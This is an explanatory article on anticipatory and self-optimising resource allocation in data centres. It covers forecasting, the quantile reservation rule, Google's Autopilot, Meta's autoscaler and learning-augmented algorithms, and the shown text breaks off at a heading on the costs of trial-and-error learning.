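# Self-optimising resource allocation: how systems that anticipate demand work and what oversight they need

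## What it means to allocate resources ahead of demand

Resource allocation means dividing a limited supply, such as computing power, electricity, hospital beds or working hours, among competing uses. People still do much of this by hand, but in large data centres software does most of it, because demand for computing can double within minutes and no operator could adjust thousands of machines that quickly. An *allocator* is any system that determines how much of a limited resource goes to each use, and when.

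Many allocators use *reactive allocation*, adjusting capacity only after demand changes. *Anticipatory allocation* adjusts capacity in advance, based on a forecast. A *reservation* is capacity that an allocator sets aside before the demand for it arrives.

An allocator's *strategy* is the rule that determines what it allocates from what it observes. "Run one server for every 50 requests a second" is a crude but complete strategy. Machine-learning researchers call a strategy a policy. The *objective* is the quantity that designers build the allocator to raise or lower, such as the cost of servers plus a penalty for every failed request. A *service-level objective* is narrower, a stated target for service quality such as answering 99.9% of requests within 200 milliseconds. It doesn't include cost, so an operator could meet it by running ten times as many servers as the service needs.

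### One evening surge

A web service might need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 20. This means that if demand follows the usual bell curve, the service needs between 80 and 120 servers about two thirds of the time. A new server takes five minutes to start. At 19:00 the service needs 100 servers and has exactly 100 running. Demand then climbs by 8 servers a minute until 19:05, when it levels off at 140.

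The reactive allocator checks demand once a minute and orders any servers needed beyond those already running or starting. The anticipatory allocator has a forecast of the surge, which we assume for now is exactly right, and places each order five minutes before the servers are needed: eight servers at 18:56 for use at 19:01, eight more at 18:57, and so on.

| Time | Servers needed | Running (reactive) | Short (reactive) | Running (anticipatory) |
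|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 19:01 | 108 | 100 | 8 | 108 |
| 19:02 | 116 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 19:03 | 124 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 19:04 | 132 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| 19:05 | 140 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 19:06 | 140 | 108 | 32 | 140 |
| 19:07 | 140 | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| 19:08 | 140 | 124 | 16 | 140 |
| 19:09 | 140 | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| 19:10 | 140 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The reactive allocator detects the rise immediately and orders the right number of servers, but the first doesn't arrive until 19:06, after demand has stopped climbing. Each of the 40 extra servers arrives five minutes after the service first needs it, so the shortage totals 40 × 5 = 200 server-minutes, regardless of the shape of the climb. In general, if demand rises by *R* and capacity takes *L* minutes to arrive, a purely reactive system with no spare capacity falls short by *R* × *L*.

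Whether 200 server-minutes is a lot depends on the service-level objective. A day's work at an average of 100 servers comes to 144,000 server-minutes, and a 99.9% target leaves room for 144 of them to go badly. If every request that lacks a server misses the target, this one surge uses up more than the whole day's allowance. (That is probably too kind to the reactive system, since an overloaded service tends to slow down for everybody.)

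Real forecasts contain errors. Suppose demand is forecast to level off at 130 servers but reaches 140, and the allocator also orders extra servers whenever it measures a shortage. The total shortage is then 50 server-minutes, because the five-minute delay applies only to the 10 servers that the forecast missed. If the surge never comes and 40 servers stand idle for half an hour, the operator has paid for 1,200 unused server-minutes. How much capacity to reserve depends on how that waste compares with the harm of a shortage.

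A service can also get through the surge without a forecast by keeping spare capacity running permanently. *A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems* (Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an administrator who keeps three web servers at most 66% busy, so that two can take over the whole load if the third fails. At that level, the service in the table would run about 150 servers for a demand of 100, and a climb to 140 would do no harm. But it would also pay for about 50 idle servers around the clock, wasting as much in a day as sixty of those half-hour false alarms. The case for anticipation is therefore mostly about money, and it is strong where capacity is slow to arrive and spare capacity is expensive, but weak where a new server starts in a second or two.

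Cloud services face several delays of this kind. Many of them run on Kubernetes, an open-source system that spreads copies of a program over a pool of machines. One of its standard components adds copies when a measurement such as processor use crosses a threshold. If the copies no longer fit, another component adds machines, which takes longer because the cloud provider has to supply them. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) reviews attempts to avoid these delays by anticipating demand. It describes threshold rules as simple, stable and common in practice, but late to respond. It reports that anticipatory scaling can cut response times, but that the benefit depends on the quality of the monitoring data and the predictions. It also describes hybrids, in which a forecast sets the planned capacity and a reactive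 rule responds to demand the forecast missed, as in the example with the forecast of 130.

Organisations allocate resources ahead of demand wherever capacity takes time to prepare. Grid operators schedule power stations hours before the evening peak, because a large steam plant cannot start from cold in a few minutes. A hospital that expects a wave of winter flu postpones planned operations to keep beds free. Ambulance services park idle vehicles near where they expect the next calls, to shorten the drive. Managers assign staff to shifts weeks before anybody knows how busy those shifts will be.

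### The control loop and IBM's programme of 2001

Both allocators in the table run in a loop of measuring, working out what the measurements imply, choosing a change and making it. The usual description of this loop in computing comes from an IBM programme. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) reports that on 8 March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, told engineers at Harvard that complexity had become the industry's most important problem. He proposed that computers should manage their own routine operation, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention, and the approach was named *autonomic computing* after that system.

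That October, IBM warned in its manifesto *Autonomic Computing* that there would soon be too few skilled people to keep the world's computers running. It cited estimates that supporting a billion people online would take more than 200 million workers. IBM was using this argument to sell products, so the number deserves some caution. Of the eight features IBM listed for an autonomic system, the third was that it always looks for ways to improve its own workings. The eighth, which IBM thought perhaps the most critical for users, was that it anticipates the resources they will need.

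An IBM white paper of 2001 drew the loop with only three steps: measure, decide and control. Two years later Kephart and Chess, in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), drew it with the four that engineers still use, which are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, arranged around a shared store of knowledge. Diao and colleagues spell out what each stage does:

- **Monitor:** filter and combine the raw measurements. For the web service, this turns server logs into requests per minute.
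- **Analyse:** diagnose problems and forecast. The prediction of the 19:00 surge belongs here.
- **Plan:** turn the conclusion into a set of actions in a workable order, such as starting eight servers and then sending traffic to them.
- **Execute:** carry the actions out and coordinate them with any others under way.

A reactive allocator has the same four stages, but its analysis stops at the latest measurement. This is the only difference between the two allocators in the table.

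Loops with a delay are easy to get wrong. Suppose the reactive allocator counted the servers already running but not those still starting. It would order 8 servers at 19:01, 16 at 19:02, 24 at 19:03, and keep ordering until enough were running at 19:08. By then it would have ordered 168 servers to cover a rise of 40. A loop can also overreact to noise. Diao and colleagues ran a web server for 300 seconds without feedback, then switched on a badly designed controller with a target of 50% processor use. Processor use began to swing up and down by growing amounts because the controller responded too strongly to random variation in the measurements. IBM had already listed the tolerable delay between an action and its effect as a question autonomic computing would have to answer, and in 2005 Diao and colleagues still counted lead times among the open challenges.

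IBM's engineers used "self-optimising" in different senses. For Ganek and Corbi, it meant that systems monitor and tune their resources to get the most use out of them without human intervention. An allocator with a fixed rule could meet that definition. Kephart and Chess expected systems to go further and "monitor, experiment with, and tune their own parameters", much as muscles grow stronger through exercise. The manifesto's glossary gives a third version in its entry for "adaptive algorithm", which it defines as one that changes its behaviour by comparing the results of its actions with its goals.

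The stricter definitions are the useful ones for oversight, because when a system follows a fixed rule, people can at least inspect that rule. *Self-optimising* here means that a system changes its own strategy in response to measured results, without a person writing each change. People still set the goals, even in IBM's most ambitious version. Kephart and Chess call these goals "policies", which is confusing now that machine-learning researchers use that word for the strategy.

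### Forecasting, allocating and self-optimising

IBM presented anticipation and self-optimisation as parts of one vision, but a system with one need not have the other. IBM's early products were more modest than that vision. Datamation's *IBM spruces up autonomic computing offerings* describes a set of tools with three parts: one forecast how a surge would develop, one estimated how many servers were needed to maintain the level of service, and one added the servers.

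A system can forecast demand and recommend actions without allocating anything itself. Ganek and Corbi describe five levels from manual to autonomic operation. At the "predictive" level, the system recommends actions, and staff approve and start them. It acts by itself only at the next level. A system can also optimise itself without forecasting demand or allocating resources. Ganek and Corbi mention a component of IBM's DB2 database that compares its estimates with actual results to plan later queries better, but this component reserves no capacity.

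A thermostat, the example of feedback control in IBM's glossary, allocates heat by turning the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It does not forecast, and its rule stays the same from one winter to the next.

Anticipatory allocation can be very simple and doesn't require learning. For example, a fixed timetable might start 40 extra servers shortly before 19:00 every weekday because traffic rose at that hour last year. Last year's demand serves as the forecast. The timetable takes no measurements, so there is no feedback loop. If the surge moves to 20:00, the servers will keep starting an hour early until a person rewrites the timetable.

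A scheduler that retrains nightly is harder to classify. Each day it forecasts demand and orders servers, and each night it refits its forecasting model to the newest data. It is self-optimising because refitting changes how it turns observations into allocations, and no person writes the change. Given exactly the same inputs, Monday's and Tuesday's versions may order different numbers of servers. A thermostat would do the same thing on both days, because a new temperature reading updates only its information. An engineer who checked Monday's version of the scheduler has therefore not checked Tuesday's.

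An allocator can be self-optimising without forecasting. For example, a purely reactive one might add servers at 70% processor use and lower its own threshold to 65% after a week of missed targets. The nightly scheduler may even change less of its own behaviour than this allocator does. If it refits only its forecast, its predictions improve, but the rule that turns a prediction into an order stays as its engineers wrote it.

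## Turning a forecast into a reservation

If the forecast for 19:05 is 140 servers, actual demand may still be 130 or 150, and somebody has to decide how much it is worth paying to be ready for 150. An anticipatory allocator therefore needs a forecast, preferably with an estimate of its likely error, and a rule that turns the two into a reservation.

### What to forecast and how far ahead

An allocator can forecast the expected level of demand, the peak over some period, or the whole distribution, which gives a probability for every possible level. The choice depends on what a shortage does. A program that runs short of processor time slows down and can catch up later, so the average may be enough, but one that runs out of memory usually crashes, so the peak matters more. Google built this difference into Autopilot, which sets processor and memory limits for programs in its data centres.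 For each five-minute window, Autopilot works from the full range of processor use but only each program's peak memory use (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, *Autopilot*, 2020).

The forecast has to look at least as far ahead as capacity takes to arrive, which is five minutes in the evening surge. It also has to cover the period when the decision is hard to reverse. Meta's allocator can revise its orders often, and its forecaster predicts only the next half hour (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, 2026). A scheduler that places a program on a particular machine needs a longer forecast, since the program may stay there all day and evicting it is disruptive. *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021) settles on 24 hours for that decision. In more than 95% of cases in Google's records, the peak over the next 24 hours was less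 than 5% below the peak over the next 72, because most programs finished within a day and some of the longer ones repeated a daily pattern.

### Forecasting methods

The simplest forecast worth using is that demand at 19:00 today will equal demand at 19:00 yesterday. Seasonal methods refine this by splitting past demand into a repeating pattern, a slow trend and a remainder, and extending each part forward. ARIMA, another standard statistical method, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. *ML-Based Autoscaling for Elastic Cloud Applications* (Machiraju, Kumar and Sharma, 2026), a review of 60 studies, reports that Calheiros and colleagues reached 91% accuracy with ARIMA on seasonal data. All these methods rely on records of past use, which may not include demand that exceeded capacity at the time.

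Neural networks can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but they need many examples, and a new service has few. Pretrained time-series models are an attempt to get round this. Their developers train one large network on a huge mixed collection of series, much as others train language models on text, and users then apply it to a series that was not in the collection. *CLOUDADV* (2026) gives two examples: Google's TimesFM, whose training data ran to hundreds of billions of time points, and Chronos, which converts measurements into tokens and predicts the next token as a language model would. It also points out a practical advantage, which is that a model nobody has fitted to a service has no fitted parameters to go stale when the service changes. (Its forecasts may still get worse, so operators have to watch for drift either way.)

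Meta's forecaster is statistical and shows that a production system may need only a simple model. For each service, it takes the last four days of traffic in half-hour steps, or 192 numbers. It separates the daily pattern and the trend from the remainder. A linear regression then uses past changes in the remainder to estimate how it will change over the next half hour. The system adds these parts together to produce the forecast, then discards the model and fits a new one next time. The full cycle takes less than half a second, and the system makes more than 900,000 forecasts an hour.

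Four days of data cannot show a weekly cycle. On a Monday morning, the daily pattern is based on data from Thursday to Sunday. The regression presumably corrects some of the resulting error, since it only has to predict half an hour ahead.

Gao and colleagues compared seven versions of the forecaster on production traffic from nine services. Each version modelled the daily pattern with either the polynomial curves of Meta's older system or the decomposition just described, and corrected the result using either hand-made features or a neural network. The decomposition with linear regression was more accurate than every version with a neural network. Its average percentage error was 18.6% lower than that of Meta's previous production model, so an average error of 10% would fall to about 8.1%. The neural networks probably did worse because the record was short, and a network with many parameters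 tends to fit the noise in 192 numbers. However, Meta was testing its own product, and none of the seven versions used a pretrained model.

*CloudCons* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three statistical methods, four neural networks trained for the task and seven pretrained models on about 12,000 series of resource use from Huawei, Microsoft and Google data centres. The pretrained models forecast more accurately than the others, even without any training on those series. However, the Microsoft and Google records date from 2019, so some of the pretraining collections may include them, which would make the pretrained models look more accurate than they are. Zhang and colleagues then passed the forecasts to algorithms that pack virtual machines onto as few physical machines as possible, and the more accurate forecasts did not necessarily lead to better packing.

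On this evidence, complex models don't reliably beat simple ones. A linear model seems to be enough when the forecast horizon is short and each service has its own recent history. Pretrained models look most useful where that history is missing. An operator who adopts one for its accuracy should check that the allocations improve too.

A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better decision, because the usual error measures give equal weight to forecasts that are too high and too low, and operators can rarely treat the two errors alike. Suppose a service needs 100 servers on four days out of five and 200 on the fifth, and nobody can predict which day will be busy. A forecast of 100 every day is wrong by 20 servers on average, and a forecast of 200 every day is wrong by 80. But if an idle server costs 1 unit a day and a missing server costs 9, reserving 100 servers costs an average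 of 180 units a day (100 missing servers at 9 units each, one day in five), while reserving 200 costs an average of only 80.

### The quantile rule

This asymmetry leads to a rule for how much to reserve. Let *u* be the cost of being one server short for a minute and *o* the cost of one idle server for a minute. An allocator has reserved *q* servers and could add one more. The extra server saves *u* if demand turns out to be above *q*, and wastes *o* if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as

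*u* × P(demand above *q*) > *o* × P(demand at most *q*).

The chance that demand exceeds *q* shrinks with every server added, so at some point the two sides become equal, and the allocator should stop there. If *F*(*q*) is the probability that demand is at most *q*, the stopping point satisfies *u*(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *o* *F*(*q*), which gives

*F*(*q*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

The allocator should reserve the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of forecast demand, where *u* is the cost of a missing server and *o* is the cost of an idle one. If a missing server costs nine times as much as an idle one, the allocator should reserve enough servers to meet demand 90% of the time. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

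The web service from the evening surge needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the allocator has only these two figures and demand follows a bell curve, the 90% quantile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, or about 126 servers (100 + 1.28 × 20). The 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, or about 147 servers.

| Cost of a missing server to an idle one | Quantile | Servers reserved | Average number missing | Average number idle |
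|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 126 | 0.95 | 27 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 147 | 0.07 | 47 |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 162 | 0.006 | 62 |

An allocator that reserved the expected demand would treat reserving too much and reserving too little as equally costly. With true costs of 9 to 1, this would cost more than twice as much as reserving 126.

The table also shows that a more certain forecast needs a smaller buffer above the average. The buffer is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation halves the buffer. With a standard deviation of 10, the 9-to-1 reservation falls from 126 to 113. If the allocator expects demand for 140 servers at 19:05 and its forecasts for that hour usually have a standard deviation of 5, it should reserve about 146.

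The rule assumes that each missing server does as much harm as the one before. That is probably false in an overloaded service, where the first few missing servers may only slow the service while the fortieth stops it. An operator who knows how the harm grows can still choose the reservation with the lowest expected loss, but has to calculate it over the whole demand distribution instead of reading off one quantile.

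### The value judgement in the parameter

Raising the ratio from 9:1 to 99:1 adds about 21 servers. An operator can't work out the right ratio from the demand data, because the ratio expresses how much the operator is willing to spend to spare users a failure. Somebody has to decide that, often through a setting that looks purely technical.

In Meta's system, a regression estimates expected demand, and the autoscaler reserves that forecast plus α times σ, where σ is the typical size of the forecast's errors and α is a safety factor that operators can set for each service. If the errors follow a bell curve, α = 2 is the right choice when a missing unit of capacity costs about 43 times as much as an idle one, and α = 3 is right when it costs about 740 times as much. Raising α from 2 to 3 therefore makes sense only if shortages are about 17 times as costly as the old setting implied, though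 an engineer may think of the change as a little extra caution.

Those reservations are probably less safe than the bell curve makes them look. Meta's forecaster trims any point more than three standard deviations from the recent average, fits its model, and then measures σ on the same data. Both the trimming and the reuse of the data tend to make σ too small, so the reservations may protect less against a rare spike than intended.

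A service-level objective implies a cost ratio, even if nobody states it. Machiraju and colleagues state the autoscaling problem as minimising cost while keeping service quality within a set limit, which avoids putting an explicit price on a failed request. For the service in the table, handling 99.9% of the work means averaging no more than 0.1 missing servers, which takes about 144 servers. By the quantile rule, 144 is the right number when a missing server costs about 70 times as much as an idle one. An operator who thinks that ratio is far too high or too low has a reason to change the target.

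A single ratio also treats every user alike, and the people who set it may not be the ones who suffer when the reservation is too large or too small. In a cloud service, the operator pays for idle machines and the users suffer most of the failures. In a hospital that postpones operations to keep beds free for winter flu, patients suffer in both cases. Here *u* is the harm to someone who arrives and finds no bed, and *o* is largely the harm to someone whose operation has to wait. Somebody has to put numbers on these harms before the formula can combine them.

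### Autopilot and peak prediction at Google

Google's internal cloud provides two well-documented cases of allocating resources based on predicted use. Every program there has limits on processor time and memory. The system may kill a program that exceeds its memory limit, but asking for too much memory carries only a modest charge, so engineers asked for far more than they needed. Autopilot, one of the two cases, took over setting these limits. By 2020, the programs it managed accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's fleet.

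The simpler of Autopilot's two methods assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. It gives older measurements less weight, halving the weight every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 hours for memory. It bases processor limits on average use for batch jobs, which can wait, and on the 90th or 95th percentile for services that answer users. It normally bases memory limits on the 98th percentile or the highest recent figure, depending on how much a crash would disrupt the program. It then adds a safety margin of 10–15%, somewhat less for large limits.

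Under the quantile rule, reserving at the 90th percentile makes sense when a unit of shortfall costs 9 times as much as an unused unit, and reserving at the 98th when it costs 49 times as much. Autopilot's percentiles are stricter because they measure the share of work covered instead of the share of time. Rzadca and colleagues give the example of a program that uses 1 unit for nine periods and 10 units for the tenth. A limit of 1 unit is enough 90% of the time, but 9 of the 19 units of total load lie above it. Weighting by load raises the 90th percentile to 10 units, which covers everything. The two measures also differ in the table of servers, where a reservation of 126 falls short 10% of the time but leaves less than 1% of the work undone.

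Autopilot's other method, which Google calls its machine-learning recommender, runs a large collection of simple models that differ in how quickly they discount old data and how much margin they add. Each model tests every possible limit against the job's past use. It counts the measurements above and below the limit, multiplies each count by its own weight, adds a penalty for changing the limit, and picks the limit with the lowest total. For each job, Autopilot then uses the model with the lowest total so far, with a small penalty for switching models. This comparison is fairly easy because, once the job's use is known, the system can work out how nearly any other limit would have performed.

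According to Rzadca and colleagues, the weights roughly correspond to money, with lost business on one side and infrastructure costs on the other. They apply to how often use crosses the limit, so an overrun of one megabyte counts the same as an overrun of one gigabyte, and this isn't quite the quantile rule. Google's engineers tuned the weights on saved records and then looked at the jobs with unusually bad results. If they found a result unacceptable, they gave such jobs more influence in the next round of tuning. The procedure was sensible, and it meant that a few engineers were deciding by hand whose shortages mattered most.

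The results come from a sample of 5,000 jobs of each type. Slack is the share of the memory limit that a job leaves unused. A bad day for a job is one on which memory errors killed at least five of its tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was more. The system kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills a task that exceeds a soft limit only when the machine itself is running short of memory.

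| How the memory limit was set | Average slack | Bad days in the sample | Memory errors per task per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 807 | 0.069 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 994 | 0.019 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | 131 | 0.002 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 98 | 0.013 |

Both methods wasted less memory than manual limits did and caused far fewer bad days. The machine-learning method produced more errors per task than the simpler one, partly because it is designed to let a job crash occasionally if the job has enough copies to absorb the loss. The soft-limit row is the fairest comparison with manual limits, since Autopilot gives its jobs soft limits, which reduce errors by themselves.

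The jobs in this table were not assigned at random, since owners of large jobs chose whether to use Autopilot and small jobs got it by default. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, and wasted memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. The number of job-days with any memory error fell from 348 to 48. Comparing the same jobs before and after removes most of the doubt about differences between the groups, but it leaves out any jobs for which the switch failed.

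Even perfect limits for each program would leave machines partly idle, because programs rarely peak together. Bashir and colleagues found that the peaks of individual programs typically added up to almost 50% more than the actual peak of the machines running them. Four services like the one in the running example would reserve about 503 servers separately at costs of 9 to 1. If their demands vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of only 40, and a shared reserve of 451 is enough. If all four surge at 19:00, sharing saves almost nothing.

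Google used the gap to overcommit its machines, accepting programs whose limits added up to more than a machine could provide. Under its older rule, Google expected the programs to use a fixed fraction of their combined limits. The new predictor estimated each machine's peak use in two ways and kept the higher result. One estimate was the machine's average use over the past ten hours plus three standard deviations. The other was the sum of the 80th percentiles of each program's use. Programs that had run for less than two hours counted at their full limit.

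Bashir and colleagues tested this for a month on about 24,000 machines, half with the new predictor and half with the old rule. Compared with no overcommitment, the old rule created more than 10% extra usable capacity and the predictor more than 16%. The machines with the predictor carried about 6% more actual work, yet at the 90th percentile their programs waited 5% less for a processor. The predictor had moved work away from the machines most likely to be overloaded, which the old rule could not do because it used a fixed fraction. This test is stronger evidence than the Autopilot figures because it had a comparison group.

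The experiment also shows how a value judgement can pass from one system to the next. Google tuned the new predictor to run about the same risk as the old rule, measured by how often a prediction fell below the true peak. This was a cautious choice, because the old rule had caused no major incidents in recent years. But the balance between waste and shortage therefore came from years of adjustments to the old rule, including safety checks that Bashir and colleagues describe as poorly documented.

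### Current practice

Some companies now use anticipatory allocation at large scale. Meta estimates that its forecaster saves 118,000 servers a day. A saving of this kind is plausible, since Meta's older polynomial forecasts often needed a buffer of 20–30% above predicted demand, but the figure is the company's own and depends on what Meta would otherwise have run. Elsewhere the change has been slower. Machiraju and colleagues found that the standard autoscalers from public cloud providers are still generally reactive. Many data centres keep idle machines as a safety margin, and Zhang and colleagues put average processor use worldwide at only 15–20%.

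Services that run large language models have strong reasons to forecast demand. Their processors are expensive to leave idle, and a new copy of a large model must load many gigabytes of data before it can answer anything, so capacity added only after demand rises arrives late. Their demand is also harder to describe, because it depends on both the number of requests and the length of the answers, and nobody knows how long an answer will be when the request arrives.

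Pooling makes variation in answer length matter less across the whole fleet than on a single machine. Suppose answers average 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with a standard deviation of 500. The total length of ten answers on one machine then varies by about 32% around its average, so the machine needs a generous margin. The total for a thousand answers varies by only about 3%, so for the whole fleet the main thing to forecast is the number of requests. This holds only while the lengths vary independently. If a new version of the model writes answers twice as long, demand doubles although the number of requests hasn't changed, and an allocator that forecasts only requests will reserve half the capacity it needs.

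### How far to trust a forecast

The quantile rule assumes that the forecast distribution is correct and offers no protection when it is badly wrong. Computer scientists have therefore looked for rules that do well when a forecast is good and still limit the damage when it isn't. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018) presents one for the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting skis by the day and buying a pair.

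An operator with an idle server faces the same choice. Keeping the server on is like renting, because it costs a little every minute. Switching it off avoids that cost, but restarting it costs a fixed amount, which in this example equals the cost of running it for 10 minutes. It is therefore cheaper to switch the server off at once if it will be idle for more than 10 minutes, and to keep it on if it will be idle for less. But nobody knows in advance how long it will be idle.

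Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to keep the server on for 10 minutes and then switch it off. At worst, the operator pays for 10 minutes of running and then a restart, which is twice the cost with perfect foresight. The rule is therefore called 2-competitive, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) lists it among the classical results on the problem.

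Following a forecast completely can go much worse. If the forecast is for a short spell and the operator leaves the server on until the next request, a server that sits idle all weekend runs for 2,880 minutes when a restart would have cost only 10. This is why *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* warns against using predictions naively. Its rule uses the forecast to move the switching time without removing it. The operator chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, and *b* stands for the restart cost in minutes of running:

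- If the forecast idle time is at least *b*, switch the server off after λ*b* minutes.
- If the forecast idle time is less than *b*, switch it off after *b*/λ minutes.

With λ = 0.5 and *b* = 10, the rule is to switch off after 5 minutes if the forecast is for a long spell, and after 20 minutes if it is for a short one. The table gives the cost in minutes of running.

| Forecast | Actual idle time | Perfect foresight | No forecast | Complete trust | λ = 0.5 |
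|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 minutes | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Long | Just over 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Short | 60 minutes | 10 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Short | 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the forecast is right, the operator pays at most 1 + λ times what it would pay with perfect foresight. The worst case is a long spell, in which the operator pays λ*b* for running and *b* for the restart, while the ideal cost is *b*. With λ = 0.5, this is 1.5 times the ideal. Researchers call the 1 + λ bound the rule's consistency.

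However bad the forecast is, the cost is at most 1 + 1/λ times the ideal, or 3 times with λ = 0.5. This bound is called robustness, and two kinds of mistake can reach it. After a mistaken forecast of a long spell, a request may arrive just after the server goes off, and the operator pays λ*b* + *b* when λ*b* would have been enough. After a mistaken forecast of a short spell, the server runs for *b*/λ minutes and then needs a restart, when switching it off immediately would have cost only *b*.

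A smaller λ means more trust. At λ = 0.25 the bounds are 1.25 and 5, and at λ = 1 both equal 2, because the rule then ignores the forecast. Purohit and colleagues stress that the algorithm doesn't need to know how good the predictor is, but the person choosing λ should have some idea. Suppose the forecast falls on the correct side of the 10-minute line with probability *p*. The weighted average of the two bounds is *p*(1 + λ) + (1 − *p*)(1 + 1/λ), which is lowest at λ = √((1 − *p*)/*p*). For a forecast that is right four times in five, this gives λ = 0.5 and an average of 1.8, slightly better than the 2 available without any forecast. A forecast that is right half the time gives λ = 1 and isn't worth using. (This averages worst cases, so real costs would normally be lower.)

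The modest gain, from 2 to 1.8, illustrates a weakness of such bounds. They cover the least favourable idle time, which may be rare, and don't measure the average bill. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) argues more generally that algorithms designed for the worst case are often too conservative in ordinary use, while learned ones lack guarantees when conditions change. An operator with years of stable records might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee for a lower average cost.

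The bounds also depend on the restart cost *b*, which somebody has to choose. If *b* includes only electricity and wear, the rule will switch off servers readily, and users will wait five minutes for capacity when demand returns. To include the harm of that wait, somebody must again judge how much a failed request matters.

Finally, the bounds apply to costs summed server by server, so they do not account for the effect of losing many servers at once. If 40 servers are idle at 18:50 and a single mistaken forecast leads the allocator to switch them all off before the evening surge, total running and restart costs still stay within three times the ideal. But the service then lacks all 40 servers at the same time, which may cause an outage.

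## How an allocator changes its own strategy

When demand for a web service becomes less predictable, the operator has to choose a new safety factor, unless the allocator adjusts it automatically. Some self-optimising allocators update one number every night, while others replace their own source code every few minutes. The difference matters for oversight because it determines how much of an earlier inspection still applies after a change.

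Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAlloc*, give a definition that covers the whole range. Let *A*ₜ be the mechanism that turns observations into allocations at time *t*. In a fixed allocator, such as a thermostat, *A*ₜ = *A*₀ at all times. A self-optimising allocator also has an updating procedure *U*, which uses the record *H* of past decisions and their results to produce the next mechanism:

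*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ, *H*ₜ₊₁).

People write *U*, and they determine how much of *A* it can alter.

### Four degrees of self-change

| Degree | What the system changes | What stays as people set it | Example in the web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimation | Numbers inside a rule | The formula, and the meaning of each number | In "reserve the forecast plus 1.28σ", σ rises from 20 to 25 |
| Rule learning | Which action goes with which observation | The possible observations and actions, and the reward | The allocator adds 20 servers in a situation where it used to wait |
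| Program rewriting | The code that computes the allocation | What the code must return, and the test it must pass | New code takes account of the queue of waiting requests, which the old code ignored |
| Goal change | The objective, or the limits on the allocator | Only what the system cannot alter | The penalty for a missing server falls from 9 to 1, although no higher target requires it |

Re-estimation and rule learning can both involve changing numbers, because a learned rule is often a neural network, which consists of numbers. They differ in whether people fixed the meaning of each number beforehand. An engineer knows that raising σ by 1 adds 1.28 servers to the reservation, whatever the data, but nobody can say in advance what raising one weight in a neural network will do.

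By this test, the production systems in the previous section re-estimate. Meta's forecaster refits a regression whose form never changes. Autopilot's machine-learning recommender goes slightly further by choosing a model for each job, but only from a collection that Google's engineers wrote.

It also matters whether a change takes effect while the system is running or only after somebody releases it. A nightly scheduler that refits its forecast and uses the new version the next morning changes live. If an engineer has to approve the new version first, the same change takes effect on release. A small live change can do more harm than a large released one. If a faulty sensor leads the scheduler to estimate σ as zero, the service will have no buffer that evening, whereas an engineer might spend a week testing a new program before using it.

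Approving every change is not always possible. Meta's forecaster fits hundreds of new models every second, so people can only approve the fitting procedure.

### Learning a rule from rewards

Reinforcement learning finds a rule by trial and error. At each step, the system observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a number that people define so that better results score higher. The aim is to find the action in each state that leads to the highest total reward over time.

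Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then always choosing the action that looks best. After each step, the system corrects the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ × best *Q*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

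Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the state that follows, and best *Q*(*s*′) is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α (unrelated to Meta's safety factor) sets how far one result moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Suppose the allocator for the web service makes a decision every five minutes, the time a server takes to start. The state is the number of servers running and the demand forecast for five minutes ahead. The allocator can add 20 servers, remove 20 or make no change. Five minutes later, it receives a reward of −1 for each idle server and −9 for each missing one.

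One evening the forecast is 140 and 120 servers are running. The entry for adding 20 servers is −60 and the entry for leaving the number alone is −58, so leaving it alone looks slightly better. But the allocator occasionally tries another action to improve its estimates, and this time it adds 20. Demand turns out to be 130, so 10 servers are idle and the reward is −10. The best entry for the following state is −30. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new entry is

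−60 + 0.1 × [−10 + 0.9 × (−30) + 60] = −60 + 0.1 × 23 = −57.7.

The entry for adding 20 servers is now the higher one, so the allocator will normally add 20 servers the next time it is in this state. A single result has changed the strategy without an engineer writing the change or needing to know about it.

### Why trial and error is costly on a live service

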